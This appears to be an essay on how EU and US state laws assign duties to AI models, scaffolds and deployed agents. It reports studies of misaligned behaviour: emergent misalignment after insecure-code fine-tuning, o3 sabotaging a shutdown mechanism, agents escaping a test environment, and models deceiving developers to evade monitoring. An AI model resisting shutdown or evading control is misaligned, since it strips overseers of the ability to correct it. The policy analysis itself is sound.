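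The evidence on dispositions is more striking. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin report that the resulting model gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, while models fine-tuned on secure code gave none. A similarly trained model chose Hitler as a dinner guest, a preference it can hardly have learned from examples of bad code. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the weights already contained these response patterns and that fine-tuning made them easier to reach. Other researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the "evil" character. They could produce the behaviour by adding activity along that direction and suppress it by subtracting activity.

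Prompts still matter a great deal. Arbel and colleagues list six sources of an agent's goals, and only three of them (the pretraining data and the two kinds of reward) act through the weights. The others are the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. o3 resisted less when the researchers reworded the instruction to refer to shutting down the machine instead of the model. The most defensible version of the model-level argument is therefore that the weights contain a range of dispositions and the rest of the system helps select among them, though a prompt cannot bring out a disposition that the weights do not support.

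### Changing every copy at once

Suppose 1,000 companies run refund agents on the same model, and each month every company has 100 payments that go through but whose confirmations get lost. At the duplicate rates that Li measured for this kind of failure, a weaker model would make about 18,000 duplicate payments a month and a stronger one about 500. The developer could bring about most of that improvement with one new version of the model, whereas the builders of the scaffolds would have to repair them one by one. (Better training would do much less for slow requests, which Li proved that checking alone cannot handle.)

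Regulating models also has a practical advantage. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on models from three developers, so a regulator that supervises those three can affect most of the market.

People other than the developer can sometimes change a model at the source. Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some developers let customers fine-tune models that stay on the developer's servers. Betley's team did not work for OpenAI, yet it changed GPT-4o's behaviour on subjects far removed from code. But when a company like the airline rents access to a finished model, only the developer can change the model at the source, and the company can only work around its faults.

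### The AI Act's duties for models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems built on them. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", the potential for very large-scale harm. As Nannini and colleagues explain, a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it.

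The criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to (point (e)). The European Commission says that these factors "can be decisive". It could therefore designate a model below the computing threshold because the model is unusually good at working alone with tools. In Annex XIII, autonomy is a property of a model and the amount matters, whereas in Article 3(1) it is a property of a system and almost any amount is enough.

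The reference to tools is awkward because a model can access tools only through a scaffold, and a developer that publishes only weights supplies no tools. The criterion makes more sense if it also covers the tools that the developer has trained the model to use.

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and they can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission identifies the passages in the Code's Safety and Security chapter that bear on agents. Under these, providers must consider whether a model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods, as well as its conditions of use, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. They should test the model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect in real use. The Code also suggests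 safeguards for settings in which many agents interact, such as ways to identify the model behind each agent.

Under these rules, the developer of the refund agent's model might have to test it in a loop with a simulated payment tool, even if the developer has never sold a refund agent. The Code requires an assessment of the model, but the developer cannot do one without a scaffold.

Nannini and colleagues object to calling the model an agent under EU law. They write that an agent is "an AI system—not a model", and that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects with separate duties. They read the Act correctly. But the refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the builder and the airline have few duties under the Act beyond transparency. If the agent's model has systemic risk, the model developer must follow the most demanding rules that apply to any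 part of the agent.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have gone further and passed laws that treat the model as the actor. California's SB 53 came first (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced New York's original description of the danger with California's definition of "catastrophic risk". Illinois then passed SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

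| Law | What triggers it | Harmful conduct without human involvement | Distinctive rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation | Autonomy is a criterion for designation and a subject of risk assessment | Covers models below the computing threshold if the Commission designates them |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Incident reports within 15 days |
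| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours; penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Closely follows California and New York | Annual independent audits of large developers |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* report. The audit rule is the first of its kind in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

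California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", the phrase California's AB 2885 uses for AI in general. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead borrows a definition of AI from a statute on digital voices and likenesses. The difference hardly matters, because computing power, not autonomy, triggers the duties.

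Autonomy matters more in the definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
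- "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's clause on oversight attributes the conduct to the model, but whether it applies depends on the deployed system. Suppose two banks run agents on the same frontier model, and each agent tricks customers out of more than $1 billion. Nobody checks the transfers at the first bank, so the clause applies. An employee reviews each transfer at the second, so it probably doesn't apply there, unless the review is too hasty to be "meaningful", which SB 53 doesn't define. Since the developer has to assess the risk without knowing every future customer, it would be wise to assume the least supervised use.

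Both statutes also make some allowance for the rest of the system by excluding harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

The reporting rules cover only some losses of control. Most reportable incidents must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but hurt nobody and caused modest losses, the developer would have to report the escape only if it met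 that exception's conditions.

A computing threshold lets a developer tell whether the law applies before anyone has built a scaffold, but it is only a rough guide to a model's dispositions. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future. A company also counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required computing power, so the airline would not qualify if it fine-tuned a public frontier model on a few thousand examples. Yet Betley's experiment suggests that so little training can change a model's behaviour broadly.

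### Weights that nobody is running

A file of weights on a disk cannot take actions such as issuing a refund. The philosopher David Chalmers objects on similar grounds to identifying the model with the entity a user talks to. Beckmann and Butlin summarise three of his reasons: a model is an abstract mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

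A defender of the model view can answer the point about abstraction by referring to the model as it runs, not to the file. Dispositions also exist when nothing triggers them, just as a glass in a cupboard is fragile. A scaffold without a model is equally inert, since it would assemble prompts and get no reply. Inactivity is therefore no reason to prefer the scaffold. The model may be the main source of what an agent does, but this argument does not show that the model is an agent by itself.

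The point about change is harder to answer. The refund agent repeated the payment because the prompt for that claim contained an error message. If anything in the agent "believed" the payment had failed, it was something tied to that one claim. The weights were the same before and after the error, and they were also handling other customers whose payments had gone through.

### Models, instances and conversation threads

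Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to identify that something. He avoids assuming that language models have minds by using the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire", which apply whenever attributing a belief or desire makes sense of a system's behaviour. The standard is low, and by his own example a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it. He then considers four candidates for the entity that has these states:

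| Candidate | What it would be in the refund case | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | One entity for all the companies and customers that use the same weights | It learns nothing about a particular claim and behaves differently in different settings |
| A hardware instance | A particular machine running the model | One claim may pass through several machines, and one machine may process many claims |
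| A virtual instance | The model as it runs on one claim, on whatever machines | The product may switch to a different model partway through |
| A thread | The whole series of steps on one claim | It may join together models with very different internal states |

Chalmers prefers the thread. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), he describes a thread as a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. To argue that something so scattered can still be real, he compares it to an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world but which customers easily treat as one cart. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats the comparison.

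This view gives the scaffold a large role in an agent. The scaffold sends the history of the claim to the model at each step, so without it there would be no thread. The definition also leaves unclear what happens when Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one. If the next instance receives only a summary rather than the conversation so far, a strict reader might conclude that a new thread has begun halfway through the task.

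Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers gives too little weight to the model. A model stores internal results for each token it processes and draws on them when it generates later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. A different model can't use the stored results, so it has to process the text again in its own way. If a product switched models after the words "His hunger", the first model's plan to end the line on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might end it on "habit". If the conversation instead moves to another machine running the same model, that machine rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread. The comparison also supports treating the model as the agent, since the weights determine whether a plan survives the move.

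Congdon, by contrast, suggests that two models could take turns generating single tokens and still produce a coherent reply. If so, coherence would depend more on the shared text than on any one model, but Congdon had not tried the experiment.

### One model, many characters

The same weights can produce a patient customer-service assistant in one conversation and a villain in another, which makes it hard to treat the model as one agent. Beckmann and Butlin suggest treating each stable character, or persona, as a separate mind. On their model-persona view, the mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces the persona, and it is present on every server where that persona is active. The refund agents of 1,000 companies would then be one helpful assistant working in many places. If developers trained away every other persona, each model would contain a single mind, and the original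 model view would be nearly right.

This depends on personas being distinct, and the evidence for that is still thin. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and measured their internal activity. In one model, just four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation, and in all three the main dimension ran from the usual assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons. This suggests that the characters vary in an orderly way, but it does not establish clear boundaries between them. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment that gives some evidence against treating the weights as the agent. They took a conversation in which a model had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine" and altered only the stored results from its earlier replies. In all ten trials it then called itself a "language model". The same weights could produce either character, and the record of the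 conversation determined which one appeared.

The model-persona view also implies that one mind can hold contradictory beliefs, because one instance may learn that a payment arrived while another learns that it didn't. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is strained because a person can usually remember the earlier belief, but separate instances share no memory unless a scaffold provides it.

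Arbel and colleagues argue that the choice of unit has practical consequences. They note that SB 53 covers a model that evades control but does not specify how to attribute the evasion when the model runs as millions of instances. They also mention Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, made partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. The promise can reassure a model only if the model's goals concern the survival of the weights and not, for example, of one conversation.

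Duties that fall on the developer, however, can be applied without counting instances. If one instance in a million evades control, the developer still has to find out whether the others would do so in the same situation, because they run on the same weights.

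## The case for treating the scaffold as the source of agency

The refund agent's weights could also run a chatbot that cannot pay anyone. Osmond and Jego conclude from such differences that agency comes from the software around a model. In their view, a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can write to a database is "highly agentic". They want lawmakers to focus on an agent's standing instructions, permissions, sandboxing (isolation from other systems) and loop code.

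This is right about action, since a model's output changes nothing until other software or a person acts on it. It is a weaker guide to risk. Osmond and Jego use the contrast to criticise the G7 for directing its principles at "the most advanced foundation models". But a model that only writes text can still help someone build a weapon, and a regulator may want to supervise advanced models for that reason, whether or not they are agents. The contrast also combines two things that different companies may control: the loop, which belongs to the scaffold, and write access to a database, which the business using the agent often grants.

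### Four charges against legal definitions

Osmond and Jego examine eleven texts and argue that they contain four mistakes: describing software in human terms, equating agentic AI with groups of agents, treating autonomy as a level, and mistaking retrieval for learning. Only one of the eleven, the EU AI Act, is binding law. The others include an academic working paper, a Bank of Singapore press release, and a description from *TechSonar*, the European Data Protection Supervisor's series on emerging technologies. Loose wording matters less in these non-binding texts than in a statute.

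Anthropomorphism is the most common of the four. A European Commission report on the agentic AI industry describes agents as making "judgment calls", and guidance from New South Wales describes them as perceiving, reasoning and deciding. Osmond and Jego fear that this language leads regulators to supervise a machine's judgement when they should be auditing its permissions. The British privacy regulator worries that an agent might reach personal data it does not need. Osmond and Jego answer that this happens only if a developer fails to restrict the agent's access. Yet their own definition, compiled from the documentation of six developers, uses the same vocabulary, describing an agent as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

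Restricting access also achieves less than Osmond and Jego suppose. The refund agent needs a customer's booking history to check a claim, and the same access would let it use that history to guess which customers are likely to complain and pay them first. The agent would stay within its permissions, but the airline would be using the data for a new purpose. The EDPS warns that an agent might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego dismiss this warning as treating software like a "sentient employee", but the risk does not depend on the wording.

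Osmond and Jego have a stronger argument about groups of agents. The EDPS and the Commission's report use "agentic AI" only for several agents under a coordinator. But as they point out, one model in a loop with access to a live database can do serious damage, while a group of models that only exchange messages can do little. A safety rule that used the term this way would not cover the refund agent until the airline added a second agent, even though the first could already pay a customer five times.

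Osmond and Jego's objection about learning is half right. New South Wales claims that an agent "adapts continuously through learning". Osmond and Jego reply that this is retrieval, not learning, because the weights stay fixed. They infer that a duty to recertify a system that "learns" could apply when "the system has not changed at all". But a system can change while its weights stay fixed, as when stored notes alone led the refund agent to stop asking for receipts. The inference is especially odd given their view that agency comes from the scaffold, because on that view a change in what the scaffold stores and retrieves is a change in the source of agency.

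Osmond and Jego also underrate what regulators have already done. They criticise Singapore's general framework from 2020, but two months before their paper, Singapore had launched a separate framework for agents, which advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026). Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* summarises a more concrete rule from Spain's data protection authority, the "Rule of 2", which says that no system should combine all three of uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action. The refund agent probably breaks this rule, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their records and pays without approval. The rule applies to how a system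 is configured, regardless of whether the model reasons.

They also define the AI Act's "provider" too narrowly, as the creator of the foundation model, and complain that the Act has no clear place for a company that wraps someone else's model in a loop and connects it to a customer database. Such a company is normally a provider itself, of a system rather than a model.

### Scoring a scaffold from its code

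If agency comes from the scaffold, an inspector should be able to measure it by reading code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) try this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They don't run the agent, which makes the assessment cheap and removes the risk of harm during a test. They define autonomy as a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. They score the system's possible impact by its actions and environment, and human oversight by the other three attributes below.

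The test material was AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and ten applications built with it. Three researchers scored each application. The last column shows how closely their scores agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications scoring low / middle / high | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
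| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Open access to the internet and the host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Steps fixed in advance | No limit on the number of steps | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

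Many scores depend on a single setting. An application scores high on the fourth attribute, for example, if its code sets the human input mode to "never". One application, Composio, repeatedly overrode AutoGen's default settings to run code outside a protective container, but most applications kept the defaults. This is good evidence for the scaffold view, because whoever writes a framework's defaults influences many agents at once.

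Overall agreement was a respectable 0.64, but it was lowest on actions, which matter most to Osmond and Jego's argument. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings do not show everything an application can do.

If the airline had built its refund agent with AutoGen, the agent would score in the middle for actions, because it has a fixed payment tool. It would score high for orchestration, because nothing limits its attempts, and high for the human in the loop, because no employee approves them. The two high scores would have been a useful warning. However, the scores would stay the same if the airline put a €50 cap inside the payment tool, added an idempotency key or switched to a different model, even though Li found that weaker models repeated completed actions far more often than stronger ones.

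Cihon and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Code inspection cannot detect behaviour that emerges only in use, and their scores do not cover the agent's goals, its dealings with other agents or its fallbacks after a failure. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after several failed searches, a question that cannot be answered from the scores. *Defining AI Agents* recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent requests, which requires an evaluator to run the agent.

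The method would be harder to scale up now than in early 2025. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven scaffolds, ten of them mainly for coding, and found that none runs its agent on AutoGen or any other general-purpose agent framework. Each has its own loop, so an inspector cannot search for the same few settings in all of them. Inspectors also cannot always get the code. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared thirteen open-source scaffolds but had to leave out Claude Code, Cursor and other products whose code was not public.

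A regulator that could demand the scaffold's code would be much better placed than one that could demand only the model's weights. A line of code that switches off human approval is easy to understand, and the project's version history usually records who wrote it. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way to find a disposition to repeat payments.

### Structure and degree

Osmond and Jego regard the loop as a structural change, so they think a law that refers to "varying levels of autonomy" wrongly puts a chatbot and a payment agent on the same spectrum.

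A difference in structure does not rule out differences of degree, though. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank five patterns of code by how much control they give the model:

1. The program prints the model's output.
2. The output determines which of two branches the program takes.
3. The output names a function to run and supplies its inputs.
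4. The output determines whether a loop continues and what it does next.
5. The model writes new code and the program runs it.

Each step is a change of structure, and together they form a scale. The loop is only the fourth step.

The loop also comes in degrees. Cihon and colleagues score it partly by the maximum number of automatic replies set in the code. A limit of one, which reduces the loop to a single call, scores low, a higher limit scores in the middle, and no limit scores high. Rombaut likewise finds that real scaffolds "resist discrete classification". They range from a fixed sequence of stages with no feedback to a search through many possible solutions, and the number of tools the model can call ranges from zero to 37. Eleven of the thirteen scaffolds combine several kinds of loop.

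Harm doesn't require a loop either. If the airline replaced its agent with a program that called the model once per claim and paid whatever amount the model returned, Osmond and Jego would not count the program as agentic, because it has no loop. It could still overpay every customer in a day.

The dispute is partly about wording. The AI Act's "levels" of autonomy describe AI systems in general, including spam filters, so the phrase is not a failed attempt to define agents. Osmond and Jego's own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

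Their objection does count against using only one scale. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without its user, from agency, which depends largely on its tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives each property its own five levels and treats reversibility as part of agency. Placing reversibility there is sensible, because a clerk's approval does not make a mistaken payment easier to recover. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly grades an agent's capabilities separately from what an organisation allows it to do.

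Yes-or-no tests and levels can also work together. De Macedo uses a yes-or-no test to decide that OpenAI's Codex has a genuine harness, then notes that Codex's permission modes grade how much it may do without approval. A law could similarly cover any system in which a model's output triggers actions, and set stricter duties for systems whose tools can do more and whose users check less.

### Weak models, thin scaffolds and self-written tools

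How much a scaffold helps depends on the model inside it. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a scaffold that prompts a model to write its own tools while it repairs software. Stronger models solved more problems than they did with a plainer scaffold, but the small GPT-5-Nano often got stuck in a loop, and its success rate fell from 44% to 14%.

This refutes Osmond and Jego only if agency means competence. If it means the power to change things, a confused model with write access to a database has plenty of agency and may do damage on every pass. The scaffold view is therefore most convincing for accidents, such as the duplicate refunds, and much less so for harm that takes skill. A weak model trying to break into a well-defended network, for example, would mostly fail whatever its permissions.

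Another objection is that scaffolds can be very small. Mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold for coding, has about 100 lines and a single tool. Barbaste and colleagues report that its results on a standard coding test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the comparison mixes different models. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) describes a wider shift away from scaffolding. In earlier agents, an action was *a* = *f*(*π*), where *π* is the model's policy (how likely it is to choose each action in each situation) and *f* is hand-written code that directs and constrains it. In what the paper calls model-native agents, *f* drops out and the agent's policy is *π*. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to plan and o3 to choose when to use tools, jobs that scaffolds used to do.

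Sang and colleagues' equation describes how an agent chooses an action, not how the action takes place. Even a model trained to request refunds perfectly needs software to send the money. A short scaffold may also grant great power. Mini-SWE-agent's one tool runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, so it would probably get the top score for actions under Cihon and colleagues' method. By contrast, much of what Barbaste and colleagues find in the large products is safety controls, error recovery and cost management, so a long scaffold may allow an agent to do less than a short one.

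Tools that a model writes for itself are a more serious difficulty for the scaffold view, whose appeal is that the scaffold can be inspected and has a known author. Xia and colleagues start with a scaffold that can only run shell commands, and after each step they prompt the model to consider whether a new tool would help. In one task the model wrote a program to read a specialised library catalogue format. Someone who inspected the scaffold beforehand would not have found that program.

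*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that these tools serve mainly the later steps of the same task, but other agents keep what they write. Barbaste and colleagues describe Hermes, a Nous Research agent in which a background process writes and revises "skills" (stored instructions, sometimes with scripts) after completed tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that some agents can also change their own source code.

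When a model writes its own tool, it can do so because someone at the scaffold's developer decided to let it write and run code. An inspector can find that decision in the scaffold before the agent starts. The developer can also require a person to review what the model proposes, as Google's Gemini CLI does by placing proposed skills in an inbox. Responsibility for the permission therefore remains clear.

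### Whether models reason

Osmond and Jego go further and deny that models reason at all. They write that a language model only performs "probabilistic token prediction" in order "to minimise a loss function". The second phrase describes training, since a deployed model with fixed weights is not minimising a loss function.

The first phrase accurately describes the output but does not explain how the model produces it. A chess program does only arithmetic, yet it searches for good moves. The rhyming experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe is direct evidence of planning on a small scale, and reinforcement learning rewards models for correct results, not for imitating text. It is therefore hard to argue that models do not plan or reason in any useful sense. This evidence does not show whether they deliberate consciously, as a person does.

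The legal argument doesn't depend on either claim. Arbel and colleagues use words like "want" in what they call a "purely behaviorist sense", to predict what an AI will do without assuming anything about its inner life. An airline can cap the refunds a human clerk may give without assuming the clerk can't think, and it has the same reasons to cap an AI agent's refunds. Limits outside the model matter more when the model is good at finding ways around obstacles.

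Osmond and Jego rely on their claim when they reject Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal for agents that consider whether an action would violate a treaty, and refuse if it would. They call this "advanced prompt engineering" and prefer access controls. They only need to show that a model's refusal is less reliable than a block in ordinary code, which is true even if the model reasons well. But the two safeguards suit different cases. Code can easily stop any refund above €400, but it cannot easily judge whether a customer's story is plausible, and few treaties are precise enough to turn into a list of forbidden function calls.

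## The case for treating the deployed system as the agent

A block in ordinary code stops only what someone has decided to block, and the company using the agent often makes that decision. The airline sets the refund cap, chooses whether a clerk must approve payments and determines which records the agent can open. Some lawyers and policy researchers therefore want the law to treat the whole deployed system as the agent, rather than the model or the scaffold. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, and criticises the EU AI Act for regulating "discrete technical artifacts" instead.

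Their best example is a vending machine business that Anthropic had its model Claude run in its offices. After a month it had lost money, but results improved substantially with newer models and a second agent acting as "CEO". The same system then ran a machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was not a controlled comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the new setting. But tests in Anthropic's offices alone would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the Journal.

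### Models and systems in the AI Act

The European Commission has said that the AI Act has no separate category for agents because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. An agent will "typically" contain at least a general-purpose model, and it will be an AI system because it will usually have some kind of interface. In that case, the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission says only "typically" because people use "agent" for different things. For instance, an agent built on a narrow model that can only process refunds would come under the system rules alone.

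Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential part of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A text box is enough, so an ordinary chatbot qualifies, as does a model in a scaffold that can issue refunds. An agent that works in the background with no screen should qualify too, since the recital mentions the interface only as an example.

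Recital 97 counts against treating the model as the agent, because a model alone is never an AI system under the Act, however capable it is. It gives less support to the idea that an agent exists in law only when in use. A company that packages a model with a scaffold and offers it for sale has put an AI system on the market before any airline switches it on. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems says that a provider must assess the intended use before release and that a system can be high-risk without any actual use. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons reads the same draft as requiring classification to reflect the "combined impact of the system as deployed". The two readings are consistent only if "as deployed" means as the provider expects customers to deploy it.

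Nannini and colleagues distinguish two regulated objects, the model and the system, which belong to different companies in the refund case. The model's developer must supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise its training data, and it has further duties if the model poses systemic risk. The company that built the agent is the provider of the system, and the airline is its deployer. If one company makes both the model and the agent, it has both sets of duties. Staes-Polet (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the report *Ahead of the Curve* from the think tank The Future Society.

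Because the Act regulates the model and the system separately, nobody has to decide which one is the agent before assigning duties. The model's developer has duties even if it sells only a component, as does the builder that wraps someone else's model. The Act does less to bind the airline, because its main duties for deployers, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring for risks, apply only to high-risk systems, and the refund agent probably isn't one. The cap and the clerk's approval distinguish the deployed system from the product the airline bought, but the Act requires neither.

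Some rules apply whatever the risk class. The Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. If the refund agent learned to pressure confused elderly customers into giving up large claims, it could breach the second ban. Since August 2, 2026, people must also be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. This is harder to ensure with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent may email someone who never chose to talk to it.

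### From refunds to job applicants

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, its external actions, and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, since most agents share the same one.

The refund agent's scaffold opens a record, has the model compare it with a written policy, and sends the result to another program. Suppose the builder sells a second version to the airline's personnel department. The weights and the loop are identical, but the records are now CVs, the policy is a job description, and the result goes to recruitment software.

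| | Refund version | Hiring version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and scaffold | Same | Same |
| Action | Pays or refuses a claim | Ranks applicants and drafts rejections |
| People affected | Customers who want money back | People who want a job |
| Class under the AI Act | Transparency rules only | High-risk, under Annex III |
| Builder's duties as provider | Make clear that customers are dealing with an AI | The same, plus risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment |
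| Model developer's duties | Same | Same |

The builder's duties change substantially once the high-risk rules apply, even though the model and the loop stay the same. The bottom row supports the two-object reading, because moving the agent to another department doesn't change the duties attached to the model.

The hiring version may well be less autonomous than the refund version. If it only ranks applicants and a recruiter makes every decision, it has no action autonomy on the OECD's scale, while the refund version pays people without human oversight. The hiring version is still high-risk, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that human involvement does not automatically change that. The legislature cared more about what people stood to lose than about autonomy. This is reasonable because a company can usually correct a wrong refund, whereas an applicant whom the agent ranked too low may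 never find out.

Nannini and colleagues go too far when they write that an agent's architecture "never" triggers a duty. By their own account, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent that customers download but may not cover the same agent offered as a web service. The number of operations used in training also helps determine which models carry systemic risk. Of their three facts, external actions do little to determine whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk, but they matter more for other laws. Nannini and colleagues recommend checking whether each tool processes personal data, interfaces with a connected device, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector, since each of these may bring in another statute.

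Their practical advice is still sound despite these objections. They tell providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data it touches, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. AAIF, an industry body, makes a similar recommendation in *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, using a refund agent as its example. After a payment, the company may have to explain which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. An inspector could not answer the last two questions from the weights and the scaffold's code alone.

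### Agents without a single purpose

Under the AI Act, a system's risk class depends largely on its intended purpose, as specified by the provider in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. That purpose is obvious for an agent sold to process refunds, but harder to identify for one sold for "office work", which could have hundreds of purposes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult for a provider to avoid the high-risk rules simply by describing its agent as something else. Until then, it was unclear whether a provider could do this. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding such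 uses in the terms of service would not help if the provider's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity", while Hogan Lovells calls it "a very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. Both descriptions are fair because the draft reverses the default. A provider that says nothing about high-risk uses now risks having its system treated as high-risk.

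Nannini and colleagues think the maker of a general office agent can either exclude high-risk uses, both by contract and by technical means, or build the product to the high-risk standard. Technical exclusion is only partly possible. The scaffold can block connections to recruitment software, but an employee can still paste forty CVs into the prompt, and ordinary code would have trouble distinguishing them from other text.

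Oddly, the draft could also classify identical agents differently. If two companies sold the same agent, one with clear exclusions in all its materials and one without, only the second would be high-risk, even if every customer of both companies used it just to write up minutes. The classification would depend on the paperwork and not on the model, the scaffold or the deployed system. The Commission could reply that a provider has to know its duties before release, when there is no actual use to examine. That is a good reason for the rule, but it also means that an agent has to be classified under the Act before anyone can observe how the deployed system is used.

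### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with uses that the provider did not intend. According to the European Commission's draft, another company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the airline never bought the hiring version, and its personnel department uses the refund agent to rank applicants for cabin crew. The airline has changed the agent's purpose and becomes its provider. It must now assess and document a system it did not build, running on a model it cannot inspect. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) finds "a degree of legal fiction" in this, because many of a provider's duties assume knowledge or control that a user doesn't have. The law firm also asks whether merely using a system for a new high-risk task is enough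 to change its purpose. It probably should be, because the rule refers to a change of purpose, not of software, and a company could otherwise avoid the duties by leaving the code unchanged. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

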